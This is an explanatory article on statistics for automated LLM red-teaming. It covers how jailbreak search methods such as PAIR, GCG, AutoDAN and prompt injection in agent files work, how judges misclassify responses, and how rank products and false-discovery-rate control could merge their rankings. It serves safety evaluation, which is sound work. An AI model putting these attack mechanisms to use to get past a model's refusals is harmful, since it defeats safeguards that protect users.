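# Combining rankings from several automated red-teamers with rank products, and controlling false discoveries in the result

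## What are automated red-teamers, and what does false-discovery control promise?

An automated red-teamer is a program that searches for prompts on which a language model fails. Developers train chatbot models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud, and a failure usually means that the model complied with one. Human testers did this work first and still do some of it, but they are slow and expensive, while a program can try thousands of prompts overnight. The program outputs a list of prompts, each with a score. A tester who runs several programs gets several lists whose rankings differ.

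The rank product is a statistic that biologists devised to find genes whose activity changes consistently across repeated experiments. It merges several rankings into one and comes with a way of estimating how many entries rank near the top by chance. In red-teaming, it would give a developer a single list of risky prompts with an error rate. Whether the developer should trust that error rate depends on how red-teamers work and on what statisticians mean by a false discovery.

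### The red-teaming loop

Nearly all of these programs run the same loop, starting from seed data (harmful requests, example prompts or templates). The program proposes a prompt, often by altering a seed, and the target model, the model under test, responds. A judge (a classifier, another language model or sometimes a person) decides whether the response counts as a failure. The program uses that verdict to choose its next prompt, and the loop repeats until the budget runs out.

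Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a complete automated red-teamer in *AutoRedTeamer*. One component writes seed prompts from either a broad category of risk or a specific scenario. Another picks an attack from a library, using a record of how often each attack has worked and how many queries it took. A judge scores each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise, and a separate check tests whether the altered prompt is still relevant to the original risk. The program rewrites or replaces prompts that fail or are no longer relevant. The attack success rate, which most papers in the field report, is the average of the judge's scores over all test cases.

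*OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that splits the red-teaming loop into separate modules for the target, dataset, attack and judge, so a tester can swap one without changing the others. The framework includes 37 attack methods. Two methods with different names may therefore share the same target, dataset and judge, and differ only in the attack.

Judges vary widely. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the judge as a function of the response and the *original* harmful request. It leaves out the altered prompt because the wording may have changed too much to be used for matching intent. *AutoRISE* (2026) counts a success only when at least two of three judges agree. Other methods ask a language model for a score from 1 to 10.

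The methods differ mainly in how they choose the next prompt to try. Token search changes a prompt one word or word-fragment at a time, guided by the target's internal gradients or output probabilities where the tester can see them. Rewriting methods use an attacker model, a second language model that rephrases the prompt in light of earlier responses. Evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts, mutates them at random and breeds new ones from the best scorers. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model itself by rewarding it for prompts that succeed. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025), which takes this approach, gathered 7,000 harmful requests, largely from existing public collections. Agents such as AutoRedTeamer select from a library of ready-made attacks, and some extend the library by reading new research papers. The boundaries between these families are blurred. Xu and colleagues' table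 lists AutoDAN, a 2023 method, among the probability-guided searches, while Wang and colleagues' table lists it among the genetic algorithms.

### Why merge several lists?

Teams rank prompts because following up on them costs money. Someone has to read the prompts and responses, decide which failures are real, and repair the model or put a filter in front of it. A team with time for fifty prompts wants the fifty most likely to show real failures.

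The other reason is that each method makes its own mistakes, including missing failures that another method finds. Wang and colleagues found that the model Grok 4.1 Fast failed 1.5% of the time under a method called RedQueen and 90.5% under another, X-Teaming. A tester who had run only RedQueen would have thought the model almost invulnerable.

Other mistakes are false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successes, but manual inspection showed that most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, which the scorer had matched as a string. The paper estimates that scorers of this kind flag about 90% of genuine successes and about 30% of benign responses. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 attempts really succeeded, such a scorer would flag about 45 of them and about 285 of the other 950, so about 86% of its reported successes would be false.

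Attacker models add a different kind of error. *CoP* (2025) points out that they sometimes drift from the original request and produce a prompt for something else. A judge that scores only the harmfulness of the response can then record a success for the wrong request, so CoP adds a second score for the similarity between the new prompt and the original.

Luck also affects the results, because a model may refuse a prompt four times and comply the fifth. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) therefore treats jailbreak testing as a question of how often a model fails. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) repeatedly tested a small Qwen model, given no safety instructions, on the same 313 prompts. After five responses per prompt, 36 prompts had produced at least one failure by a binary safety measure, and after 25 responses, 57 had. A score from one or two runs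 therefore depends partly on which runs the tester happened to see.

Scores from different programs are also hard to compare. *HarmBench* (2024), an early attempt at a standard evaluation, argued that papers had each built their own evaluation, which left the ranking of methods unclear. Even when attacks are tested on the same set-up, their ranking depends on how they are scored. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) ranks nine attacks on each of 100 harmful behaviours, once under each of two scoring objectives. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average correlation between the two rankings was 0.59 for the model Gemma 3 and 0.79 for Gemma 4. Rankings of prompts could be more or less stable than these rankings of attacks.

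Using ranks removes the problem of units. One program may score prompts from 1 to 10 and another by probability, but both scores put the prompts in order, and the rank product needs only that order. Merging the rankings is sensible if the programs make different mistakes, because a prompt near the top of several lists then probably belongs there.

### A thousand harmless prompts

For a single prompt, the null hypothesis is that the prompt is harmless, meaning that the target's failure rate on it is at or below a threshold the tester set beforehand. The p-value measures how surprising the data would be if that hypothesis were true. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, define it informally as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If a prompt has a p-value of 0.03, a harmless prompt would score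 at least as high 3% of the time. This does not make the prompt 97% likely to be risky because, as the statement stresses, a p-value describes data in relation to a hypothesis and does not measure the probability that the hypothesis is true. A small p-value can also mean that some other assumption in the model was wrong.

If a tester runs 1,000 harmless prompts and flags every one with a p-value of 0.05 or less, about 50 will be flagged, since each has a 5% chance, and all of them will be false alarms. This is the problem of multiple testing, in which a threshold strict enough for one test produces many false alarms over a thousand tests.

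If the pool also contains 100 risky prompts and the test catches 80 of them (again an illustration), the list has 130 entries, of which 50, or 38%, are false. The 5% was the share of harmless prompts that get flagged, but a reviewer wants to know how much of the flagged list is harmless, and that depends on how many risky prompts were in the pool.

Before 1995, the usual approach was to limit the chance of even one false alarm, most simply by dividing the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 prompts and a threshold of 0.05, each prompt would need a p-value below 0.00005, and many risky prompts would miss that cutoff. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict criterion, the false discovery rate (FDR). The FDR is the expected value of V/R, where R is the number of entries on the list and V is the number of false ones, with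 the ratio counted as zero when the list is empty. One of their motivating cases was screening chemicals for drug development, where, as in red-team review, a few false leads are tolerable but too many would burden the confirmatory work that follows.

"Expected" means averaged over imagined repetitions of the whole exercise, so the share of false discoveries in any particular list may be much higher or lower. In the all-harmless pool, every discovery is false, so V/R is 1 whenever the list is not empty, and the FDR equals the probability that the list is not empty. With the simple 0.05 threshold, that probability is practically 1. A procedure that holds the FDR to 5% would have to return an empty list at least 95% of the time for this pool.

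Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position k at which the k-th p-value is no more than kq/m, where q is the tolerated rate of false discoveries, and flags everything up to that position. They tried it on 15 comparisons from a trial of heart-attack treatments, with q at 0.05. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by 15 left three significant results. Their procedure added a fourth, the reduction in deaths, because its p-value of 0.0095 is below 4 × 0.05/15, or about 0.013.

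Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below q when the tests are independent, however many of the null hypotheses are false.

### Estimating a rate and controlling it

Ghosh (2008), in *Multiple testing procedures under confounding*, describes two classes of false discovery rate (FDR) methods. Control methods take a tolerated rate and return a list of discoveries, with a proof that the expected share of false entries stays within that rate. Estimation methods take a cut-off the user has already chosen and return an estimate of the FDR at that cut-off.

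With m prompts and a cut-off of t, at most about m × t harmless prompts should be flagged, and dividing that number by the total flagged gives an estimate of the share that are false alarms. In the mixed pool above, the estimate is 1,100 × 0.05 = 55 false alarms out of 130, or 42%, against a true figure near 38%. The estimate is too high because it treats all 1,100 prompts as though they might be harmless. *False Discovery Rate Adjustments for Average Significance Level Controlling Tests* (2022) explains why, for independent p-values, the estimate at a fixed cut-off is too high on average.

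The two classes are closely related but not interchangeable. *Dynamic adaptive procedures that control the false discovery rate* (2017) observes that the 1995 procedure amounts to finding the largest p-value at which this estimate is still within the tolerance.

Gao (2026), in *Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control*, describes a problem that also applies to a red team with a fixed review budget. An investigator with data on 3,170 genes in breast tumours wants about 50 of them for follow-up. The standard procedure returns none at a tolerated false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.05 and nearly 200 at 0.50. Raising the rate until the list is long enough gives 51 genes at about 0.22, but reporting that rate as if it had been chosen in advance is not valid. Gao shows by counterexample that the procedure need not control the FDR when the rate is chosen from the same data being tested. Gao's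 method mixes in artificial p-values that are null by construction, chooses the rate while the labels marking them as artificial are hidden, and then runs the test. This yields 64 genes at a reported rate of 0.24, and the FDR guarantee holds if the p-values are independent.

The figure usually reported with a rank product is an estimate. It divides the number of entries expected by chance by the number observed. Benjamini and Hochberg had already considered a ratio of this kind and noted that it is neither the actual proportion of false discoveries nor the expected one.

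### Two assumptions and a deck of cards

All of this assumes that the tester knows how harmless prompts behave. For rank lists, testers usually find this out by shuffling the lists many times and seeing what chance alone produces. Shuffling adds two assumptions that are easy to confuse.

In a well-shuffled deck of 52 cards, every card is equally likely to be in every position, and swapping the names of any two cards changes no probabilities. Statisticians call such cards exchangeable. If the ace of spades has a bent corner and tends to end up near the top, the cards are no longer exchangeable, even if the dealer is honest.

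Two decks are independent if a card's position in one gives no information about its position in the other, as when two dealers shuffle separately. The chance that a given card lands in the top five of both decks is then (5/52)², about 1 in 108, and the two top fives share only about half a card on average. Suppose instead that the second dealer copies the first dealer's order. Each deck on its own is still perfectly shuffled, with every card equally likely to be in any position. But the top fives now always match because of the copying, so the match is not evidence that those cards are special.

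Two automated red-teamers can also agree falsely when they work separately. If an item has a feature that makes both rank it highly whether or not it is a real failure, it will appear near the top of both lists more often than it would if the rankings were random.

Shuffling the ranks underestimates how many harmless prompts reach the top of several red-teamers' lists at once if two red-teamers rely on the same faulty judge, or if a harmless prompt is full of alarming words and every red-teamer scores it too high. The stated error rate is then too low. Ghosh gives the same warning for genetics, because permutation methods assume exchangeability under the null hypothesis and a hidden common cause violates that assumption.

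### What nobody seems to have tried

No published study appears to have applied rank products to the output of automated red-teamers. Related papers use similar methods for other purposes. *Cannot See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) aggregates rankings of attack methods, based on the harmfulness of the text they elicit. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports significance tests that compare whole red-teaming frameworks. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure in research on improving prompts.

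The most closely related work is probably *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses that procedure to list documents that a model may have trained on. A false discovery in that setting is a document that was not in the training data. The guarantee depends on an explicit assumption that the scores of such documents are exchangeable with those in a calibration set. Red-teaming has no agreed counterpart to that assumption, and a rank product also requires the red-teamers' rankings to be independent.

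So the case for the method has to come from its parts. Suppose several red-teamers rank the same prompts and a developer merges the rankings by rank product. Does the merged list's false discovery rate mean what a reader would expect? If not, what would the developer have to add or change to make it so?

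## Can different red-teamers rank the same prompts?

A rank product combines K orderings of the same N items. Gene experiments provide these because they all measure the same genes, but red-teamers mostly don't, since each writes its own prompts. Even if two red-teamers start from the same harmful request, they will end up with different prompts, and neither will have a score for the other's. A team therefore has to decide what counts as an item before it combines the rankings.

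The analysis could rank the harmful requests that all the red-teamers start from. It could also pool every prompt they write and have each red-teamer's scorer rate the whole pool, or group similar prompts and rank the groups.

### Ranking shared requests

The simplest candidate pool is a set of harmful requests. Every method attacks every request, and a request ranks high if the method succeeded on it easily. In *AJAR*, Dou and Yang (2026) collected such data by running three conversational attacks on the same 200 HarmBench requests, with at most seven turns of dialogue per attack. They also compared two implementations of one attack, Crescendo, request by request. Both succeeded on 160 requests. Dou and Yang's version finished in fewer turns on 72 of these, the older version on 46, and the two tied on 42. Turning such records into rank lists would be easy.

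This approach shows the developer where the model is weak but not which text to test or block, because several methods may have easily succeeded on the same request with quite different wordings.

A method's ranking also depends on how the method is configured. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested PAIR, an attack in which a second model revises the prompt after each refusal, with three instruction templates on 100 requests. Against the model Mistral-7B, the best template succeeded on 69 requests, and at least one of the other two succeeded on 19 more. With a different attack, the best of 36 settings succeeded on 81 requests, and at least one setting succeeded on each of the 100. A request could therefore rank low for a method only because the tester chose settings that don't work on it.

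### Scoring one pool of prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, pooled prompts from four single-turn attacks, which they ran on 200 HarmBench requests with four development models as targets. They scored each prompt by how many of the four models it worked on, and kept the top 500 as a benchmark. On ten other models, those 500 prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time, against 53.1% for 500 drawn at random from the pool. Ranking prompts in a common pool can evidently pick out the effective ones.

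The items are now fixed texts that a reviewer can read and rerun. But each red-teamer's ranking now depends only on its scorer, not its search, so two red-teamers with the same judge would supply nearly the same list twice. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by using one judge and several models, so their work doesn't show how well rankings from several scorers would combine.

Each scorer would also tend to favour its own method's prompts. A method keeps the prompts that score well on its own scorer, and some of them score well by luck. Running the target again on every prompt before scoring removes the luck but not the scorer's systematic errors, which the search may have had thousands of chances to find.

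Prompts for easy requests can also crowd out prompts for the others. Zhang and colleagues' top 500 prompts covered only 77.5% of the requests, leaving 45 with none. Choosing the best prompts request by request restored full coverage but cut the success rate to 73.3%. Taking the best prompt for each request first, then filling the remaining places by score, gave full coverage and a success rate of 80.3%. That is a sensible compromise for a benchmark, but the selected prompts are no longer the top of a single ranking, which is what a rank product's error estimate describes.

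### Grouping similar prompts

*Jailbreak-R1* rewards its attacker model for varied prompts, measuring how similar two prompts are by their overlapping word sequences and their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). A team could use similar measures to group close matches from different methods, then rank the groups separately for each method, using that method's best prompt in each group.

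The result then depends heavily on how coarse the groups are. In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with access to tools using an adapted version of Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm that keeps an archive of situations it has reached. The program treated two situations as the same if the agent had behaved the same way in both. Since the agent usually refused and did nothing, 96% of the attack intents fell into a single group, so deleting a secret file and sending data to an outsider counted as the same item.

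If the groups are very fine, few of them contain prompts from more than one method, so most entries are missing. Group size also affects the best score in each group. If 44 equally harmless prompts fall into one group of 40 and one of 4, the larger group will usually have the higher best score because it is the best of more draws.

Shared requests are probably the best choice when the methods must search freely, since every method then has a result for every item. A pool of fixed prompts suits a developer who wants error rates for particular texts. A team that ranks requests can get some of the same benefit by deciding in advance how to select one saved prompt to represent each request. Groups seem hard to defend as the main unit, although they may help remove near-duplicate requests before ranking.

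### Four signals to rank by

Each method needs a number to sort the items by. Methods that optimise a prompt have a search loss, which usually measures how unlikely the target is to begin its reply with a chosen compliant opening. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) found that successful attempts had lower losses on average than failed ones, although the loss could stay high even when an attempt succeeded. Methods can still rank items by this loss, but a reply that opens compliantly can turn out to be harmless.

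A judge's score measures how bad a response is. Suppose prompt A always gets a mildly harmful reply that scores 0.4, while prompt B gets nine refusals that score 0 and one reply that scores 1. Prompt A ranks higher by average score, but prompt B ranks higher by maximum score. If a failure means a score above 0.5, only prompt B causes one.

The number of queries before the first success measures something different. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define it as the number of responses a model generates up to and including the first unsafe one. If each response has the same independent probability p of being unsafe, this count follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, so the riskier prompt has the lower count on average. But a single count is very noisy. If two prompts have failure rates of 10% and 5%,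 the safer one will have the lower count 31% of the time. If the attacker rewrites the prompt after every refusal, p changes between attempts, and the count depends on the quality of the search as well as the weakness of the target.

The share of repeated runs that fail comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but measuring it well takes many runs. Ten runs allow only eleven possible values, and most prompts will score zero if failures are rare. The share also depends on how randomly the target chooses its words, which testers control with a setting called temperature. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled Llama 2 models repeatedly on 100 harmful requests under 49 such settings. The average success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But higher temperatures made many requests less likely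 to succeed and raised others slightly above zero, so the order of the requests can change even when the average barely moves.

Chouldechova and colleagues mainly study the attack success rate, which usually counts the requests on which an attack succeeded, however many attempts it took. They examine a published comparison in which Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG, a token-search method, scored 0.31. Generation Exploitation could pick the best of 392 responses per request, while GCG had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. They argue that two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and both rates measure those quantities validly.

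Ranking within each method avoids part of this problem. If a method makes the same number of independent attempts on every item, it is more likely to succeed on items with higher failure rates, whatever that number is. With a large budget, however, it succeeds on nearly every item, so the items tie.

A judge's mistakes can also leave the order unchanged. Let α be an item's true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures the judge catches, and FPR the share of other responses it wrongly flags. The judge's reported failure rate is, on average, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). If TPR exceeds FPR and both are the same for every item, this rate rises with α, which preserves the order.

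A judge's error rates often differ between prompts. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures on two prompts, but wrongly flags 5% of the other responses to the first and 40% of those to the second. If the true failure rates are 20% and 5%, the reported rates will be 22% and 42.5%, and the prompt with the lower true failure rate will rank higher. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that attacks that append nonsense text may cause such errors, because they confuse the target into giving odd responses that common judges mark as harmful. In a pool that mixes prompts from several methods, such a judge would raise one method's prompts in the ranking.

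### Ties, missing entries and early stopping

Capping the search creates ties. With a limit of seven turns, a request can have only eight outcomes: success on one of the seven turns, or failure. In Dou and Yang's tests, X-Teaming succeeded on 76% of the 200 requests and ActorAttack on 51%. X-Teaming's 48 failures would share ranks 153 to 200, an average of 176.5, and ActorAttack's 98 failures would share ranks 103 to 200, an average of 151.5. A failure by the stronger method therefore counts more against a request, which is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues instead broke ties at random. This gives every item its own rank, but which items make the cut-off can then depend on chance, so a team that does this should check whether the final list changes when it breaks the ties again.

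An entry may be missing because a method never tried the item, which is different from trying it and failing. RankProd, an R package for calculating rank products, leaves missing values out by default, or replaces them with the item's median value if the user sets an option (source code in *RankProducts francesco 2*).

Leaving out missing ranks and filling them with the request's median rank are both unsafe here. Suppose a request ranks first in one list of 200 and is missing from two others. Leaving out the gaps gives it a rank product (the geometric mean of its ranks) of 1, the best possible, based on a single method. If the other two methods had tried and failed, and each failure had an average rank of 176.5, its rank product would be about 31. Filling the gaps with the median also gives 1, because it treats the other two methods as if they agreed with the first. Running every method on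 every request takes more compute, but it is the only option that doesn't require a guess.

Early stopping causes a subtler error. Davidov and colleagues call a prompt censored if its budget runs out before a failure occurs. Their guarantee requires that, for a given prompt, the budget does not depend on when the failure would have occurred. In practice, the tester can give different prompts different budgets but must set them before seeing any responses.

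Many red-teamers break this rule by design, since they drop unpromising prompts and use more queries on promising ones. A prompt dropped after two refusals may look as safe as one the model refused fifty times. Stopping after the first success is fine if the signal is the number of queries, but it distorts a failure rate, because a prompt gets a score of 100% if the model happens to fail on the first run. If the judge was wrong about that success, stopping also prevents the red-teamer from finding a real one.

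### What counts as a false discovery

From here on, a false discovery is a prompt on the final list whose failure rate in fresh, validly judged runs is at or below the threshold the team set beforehand. The runs must be fresh because the original responses helped put the prompt on the list. For example, if the threshold is 10% and a pool holds 1,000 prompts that each fail 2% of the time, running each prompt once will produce about 20 failures. If those prompts make the final list, they are false discoveries even if all the failing responses are truly harmful.

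Valid judging requires a clear definition of failure as well as an accurate judge. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, taken from a published study, with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate. Complying with only one of the requests would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A judge that correctly detects compliance would still put the acceptable requests on the list of failures.

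Bhatt and colleagues' Go-Explore study gives some idea of how common false entries are, though its definitions differ. The target was an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, and the attacks were malicious instructions hidden in files that the agent might read. A "finding" was any episode that set off a security detector. A "verified attack" was a finding in which the agent read an injected instruction, took a dangerous action immediately afterwards and completed it. In one configuration, 5 of the 26 findings were verified attacks, and the other 21 (81%) did not meet the stricter test.

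That 81% isn't a false discovery rate in the sense used here. Bhatt and colleagues verified attacks using the record of the same episode, without rerunning them, so some of the five verified attacks might rarely happen again. The figure also comes from one run with one random seed, and another configuration gave between 0 and 16 findings depending on the seed. They say that 70–90% of findings were false across their experiments, but individual runs ranged more widely. One had 18 findings and no verified attacks, and another had 10 findings and 6 verified attacks. Even so, a developer who treated the raw alerts as real attacks would usually have been wrong.

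### Eight attacks and three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how much red-teaming results depend on the judge and the search settings. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. Three judges assessed the responses. The first, keyword matching, counted an attack as successful if the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The second, a fine-tuned classifier, gave each response a risk score. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, used written criteria to score refusals as zero and other responses by how specific and convincing they were.

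The table shows the share of the 150 combinations of request and model on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
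| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

The attack that translates requests into low-resource languages, which have relatively little training text, ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses that a scoring model had selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier gave DeepInception, an attack based on fictional scenarios, no successes at all, so it isn't simply a more lenient version of the model judge. The rank correlation between the keyword and model-judge columns, calculated from the table, is about −0.46, so attacks that rank high in one tend to rank low in the other.

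Search settings also affected which attack did better. On Vicuna, with the model judge, rewriting beat DeepInception by 64% to 32% when rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each and DeepInception had one response per request. When Nguyen and colleagues cut rewriting to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. Rewriting lost both starting points and attempts, so the experiment can't show which loss mattered more.

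These are rankings of attacks, but a rank product would need rankings of requests. The totals still show that many individual verdicts changed. For the low-resource-language attack, keyword matching recorded 144 successes and the model judge 4, so the two must have disagreed on at least 140 of the 150 combinations. On Vicuna, keyword matching counted all 50 requests as successes, so all 50 would tie in a ranking based on those verdicts, and breaking the tie at random would make their order arbitrary. The model judge counted three successes, which would separate three requests from the rest and leave 47 tied.

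Repeated sampling breaks some of these ties. When Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 without any attack, none of the three judges recorded a success with one response per request. With 100 responses per request, the model judge counted at least one success on 25 requests, the classifier on 40 and keyword matching on all 50. An informal manual check found about 21. Some of the difference may come from judge errors that accumulate over many responses. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, has about a 39.5% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless responses.

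The models in the study are small, and two are old. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody had validated the model judge for this use. Two of the attacks also used that judge's model during their searches. The results therefore don't establish which attack is best, or which judge is right in every case. But the 31 translated requests are plain errors, and converting scores to ranks would not have removed them.

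A team could save all the responses and have one judge score them for every list. The ranks would then at least mean the same thing in each list, but the judge's mistakes would affect all of them.

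## How does the rank product combine several rankings?

A team can merge K rankings of the same N prompts by multiplying each prompt's ranks together and sorting the prompts by the product. It is harder to determine how small a product must be before chance becomes a poor explanation for it. Biologists who used the method took about ten years to solve this problem, although a group of astronomers solved it sooner.

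### A gene near the top of every list

*Rank products* (Breitling, Armengaud and colleagues, 2004) introduced the statistic for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. A biologist might compare treated and untreated plants a few times, because the measurements are noisy. Each repeat gives a list of genes ordered by how much their activity rose. Some gene has to come first in each list, even if only by luck, but luck is unlikely to put the same gene first in all of them. If the repeats are independent, the probability that luck puts a particular gene first in all K lists of N genes is 1/N^K. With 500 genes and three repeats, that is 1 in 125 million.

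Breitling and colleagues justified the rank product by biological reasoning rather than an elaborate statistical model. On three data sets, it gave more consistent results than a variant of the t-test, and they reported that it could sharply reduce the number of repeats an experiment needs. Needing few repeats would suit a red team, which may have only three or four methods to combine.

For a prompt with ranks r₁ to r_K, the rank product is the geometric mean of the ranks:

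RP = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_K)^(1/K)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln RP = (ln r₁ + ln r₂ + … + ln r_K) / K

The K-th root only puts the product back on the scale of ranks, so sorting by either number gives the same order. For example, ranks of 1, 2 and 2 have a product of 4 and an RP of about 1.59. In the logarithmic form, halving a rank always lowers the sum by 0.69, so a move from 100th to 50th place in one list counts as much as a move from second to first.

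The same statistic works outside biology. Lehner, Coehlo and colleagues (2010), in *The TAOS Project*, used it to look for small bodies beyond Neptune, which can dim a star for about a fifth of a second as they pass in front of it. For each telescope, they ranked the moments of an observing run, typically 27,000, from dimmest to brightest. A bird might darken the view of one telescope, but a moment that ranks near the top for every telescope probably shows something real. In their simulations, a moment that ranked tenth on three telescopes had a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, which fell to 3.7 × 10⁻¹² if it also ranked tenth on a fourth.

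### Thirteen triples in a thousand

Suppose three methods rank 10 prompts, and one prompt gets ranks of 1, 2 and 2, which gives a rank product of 4. If each method had ranked the prompts at random, independently of the others, this prompt could have received any of 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally likely triples. The p-value is the share of those triples with a product of 4 or less.

| Product | Ranks, in any order | Number of triples |
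|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 4 or 1, 2, 2 | 6 |

That makes 13 triples, so p = 0.013.

Multiplying the separate chances, 1/10 for the first list and 2/10 for each of the others, gives 0.004, which is the chance of doing at least this well in every list. This understates the chance of a product this small because it leaves out triples such as 4, 1, 1, which have the same product but are worse in one list and better in another.

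The probability of 0.013 applies to a single prompt chosen beforehand. If ten prompts are ranked at random, the expected number with a product of 4 or less is 10 × 0.013 = 0.13. The calculation of the pfp (the estimated percentage of false positives) starts from an expected count like this.

The rank product tests the hypothesis that the methods place the prompt at random among the others, which is not the same as the prompt being harmless. Heskes, Eisinga and Breitling (2014), in *A fast algorithm for determining bounds and accurate approximate p-values*, describe an extreme case in which every gene behaves identically. A t-test would then give the same result for all the genes, possibly a false positive for each. A rank product would pick out none of them, because it ranks the genes against each other and breaking the ties at random would put every list in random order.

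Heskes and his co-authors count this as an advantage, because correlated behaviour among genes can't put them all on the list together. But it also means that a red team can't tell from the rankings if the target fails on nine prompts out of ten, and the test becomes more conservative as the share of risky prompts grows. Accordingly, the first assumption listed in the RankProd software manual, *Bioconductor RankProd Package Vignette* (Hong, Del Carratore and colleagues, 2026), is that only a minority of the items have changed. The method is therefore poorly suited to a pool of prompts that a team already knows to work.

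### Fisher's method and the gamma approximation

Listing triples by hand is impractical for thousands of items, so a formula would be useful. In a single list of N prompts, a randomly placed prompt has probability r/N of ranking r-th or better, so r/N is an ordinary p-value. The rank product therefore combines K p-values by multiplying them, and the statistician Ronald Fisher had already worked out how to judge the significance of such a product.

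His argument takes three steps. First, define z as minus the sum of the logarithms:

z = −[ln(r₁/N) + ln(r₂/N) + … + ln(r_K/N)]

Small ranks make z large. Next, pretend that each r/N could be any number between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The chance that −ln(r/N) exceeds some value s is then the chance that r/N is below e^(−s), which is simply e^(−s). This is the exponential distribution. Finally, if the lists are independent, z is a sum of K independent exponential quantities, and such a sum follows a gamma distribution with shape K. For three lists, the chance of a value of z or higher is

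e^(−z) × (1 + z + z²/2)

The usual version of Fisher's method compares 2z to a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, but the test is the same. James Koziol proposed the gamma version for gene data in 2010, dividing the ranks by N + 1 instead of N.

In the ten-prompt example, z is 5.52 and the formula gives p = 0.087, nearly seven times the exact value of 0.013. The error arises because the second step treats r/N as a uniform random number. A uniform random number can be as small as 0.001, but r/N in a list of ten can't go below 0.1. Multiplying a uniform number by N and rounding up turns it into a rank. Rounding up can only make the product larger, so very small rank products occur less often than the gamma formula assumes, and its p-values are too high.

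Lehner and colleagues ran into this problem before Koziol's proposal. In 2006 they published a version of their test that used the gamma distribution, then found that the distribution was badly wrong in the tail. With four telescopes and 27,000 moments, z can't exceed 40.8, its value when a moment ranks first at all four telescopes, but the gamma distribution gives larger values a positive probability. By 2008 they were counting combinations of ranks exactly. They needed accuracy in the tail because one of their searches tested 2.3 billion combinations, with a p-value threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.23.

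The same error appears in rankings of 9,047 genes from four studies of ageing, which Heskes and colleagues reanalysed. The gamma p-value was about 20 times the exact one for the gene that rose most consistently with age, and about twice the exact one for the gene in 25th place, so the formula is least accurate for the items that matter most. Overestimating p-values doesn't add false discoveries, but it does lose discoveries. Among genes whose activity fell with age, 42 passed with exact p-values and only 30 with the gamma formula, using a threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of genes.

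### Exact counts and fast bounds

Eisinga, Breitling and Heskes derived the exact distribution of the rank product for biologists in 2013, using number theory to count the ways K ranks can produce each product. Getting a p-value means adding up the counts for every product from 1 to the observed one, which is quick for small products but slows down as they get larger. The 25th gene in the ageing data had a product of about 59 million, and its exact p-value took around two hours to compute.

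The 2014 method avoids most of that work. Let G_K(x) be the number of ways in which K ranks can have a product of x or less. If the first rank is r, the other K − 1 ranks must have a product of x/r or less, so

G_K(x) = G_(K−1)(x/1) + G_(K−1)(x/2) + … + G_(K−1)(x/N)

For the ten-prompt example, first ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4 contribute 8, 3, 1 and 1 ways, which again makes 13. The terms never increase as r grows, so their sum lies between two integrals with small corrections. Heskes and colleagues solved the integrals, which gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the p-value. The geometric mean of the two bounds is usually close to the exact p-value, but it isn't guaranteed to be at least as large. With 10,000 genes and four lists, computing an upper bound took about two milliseconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

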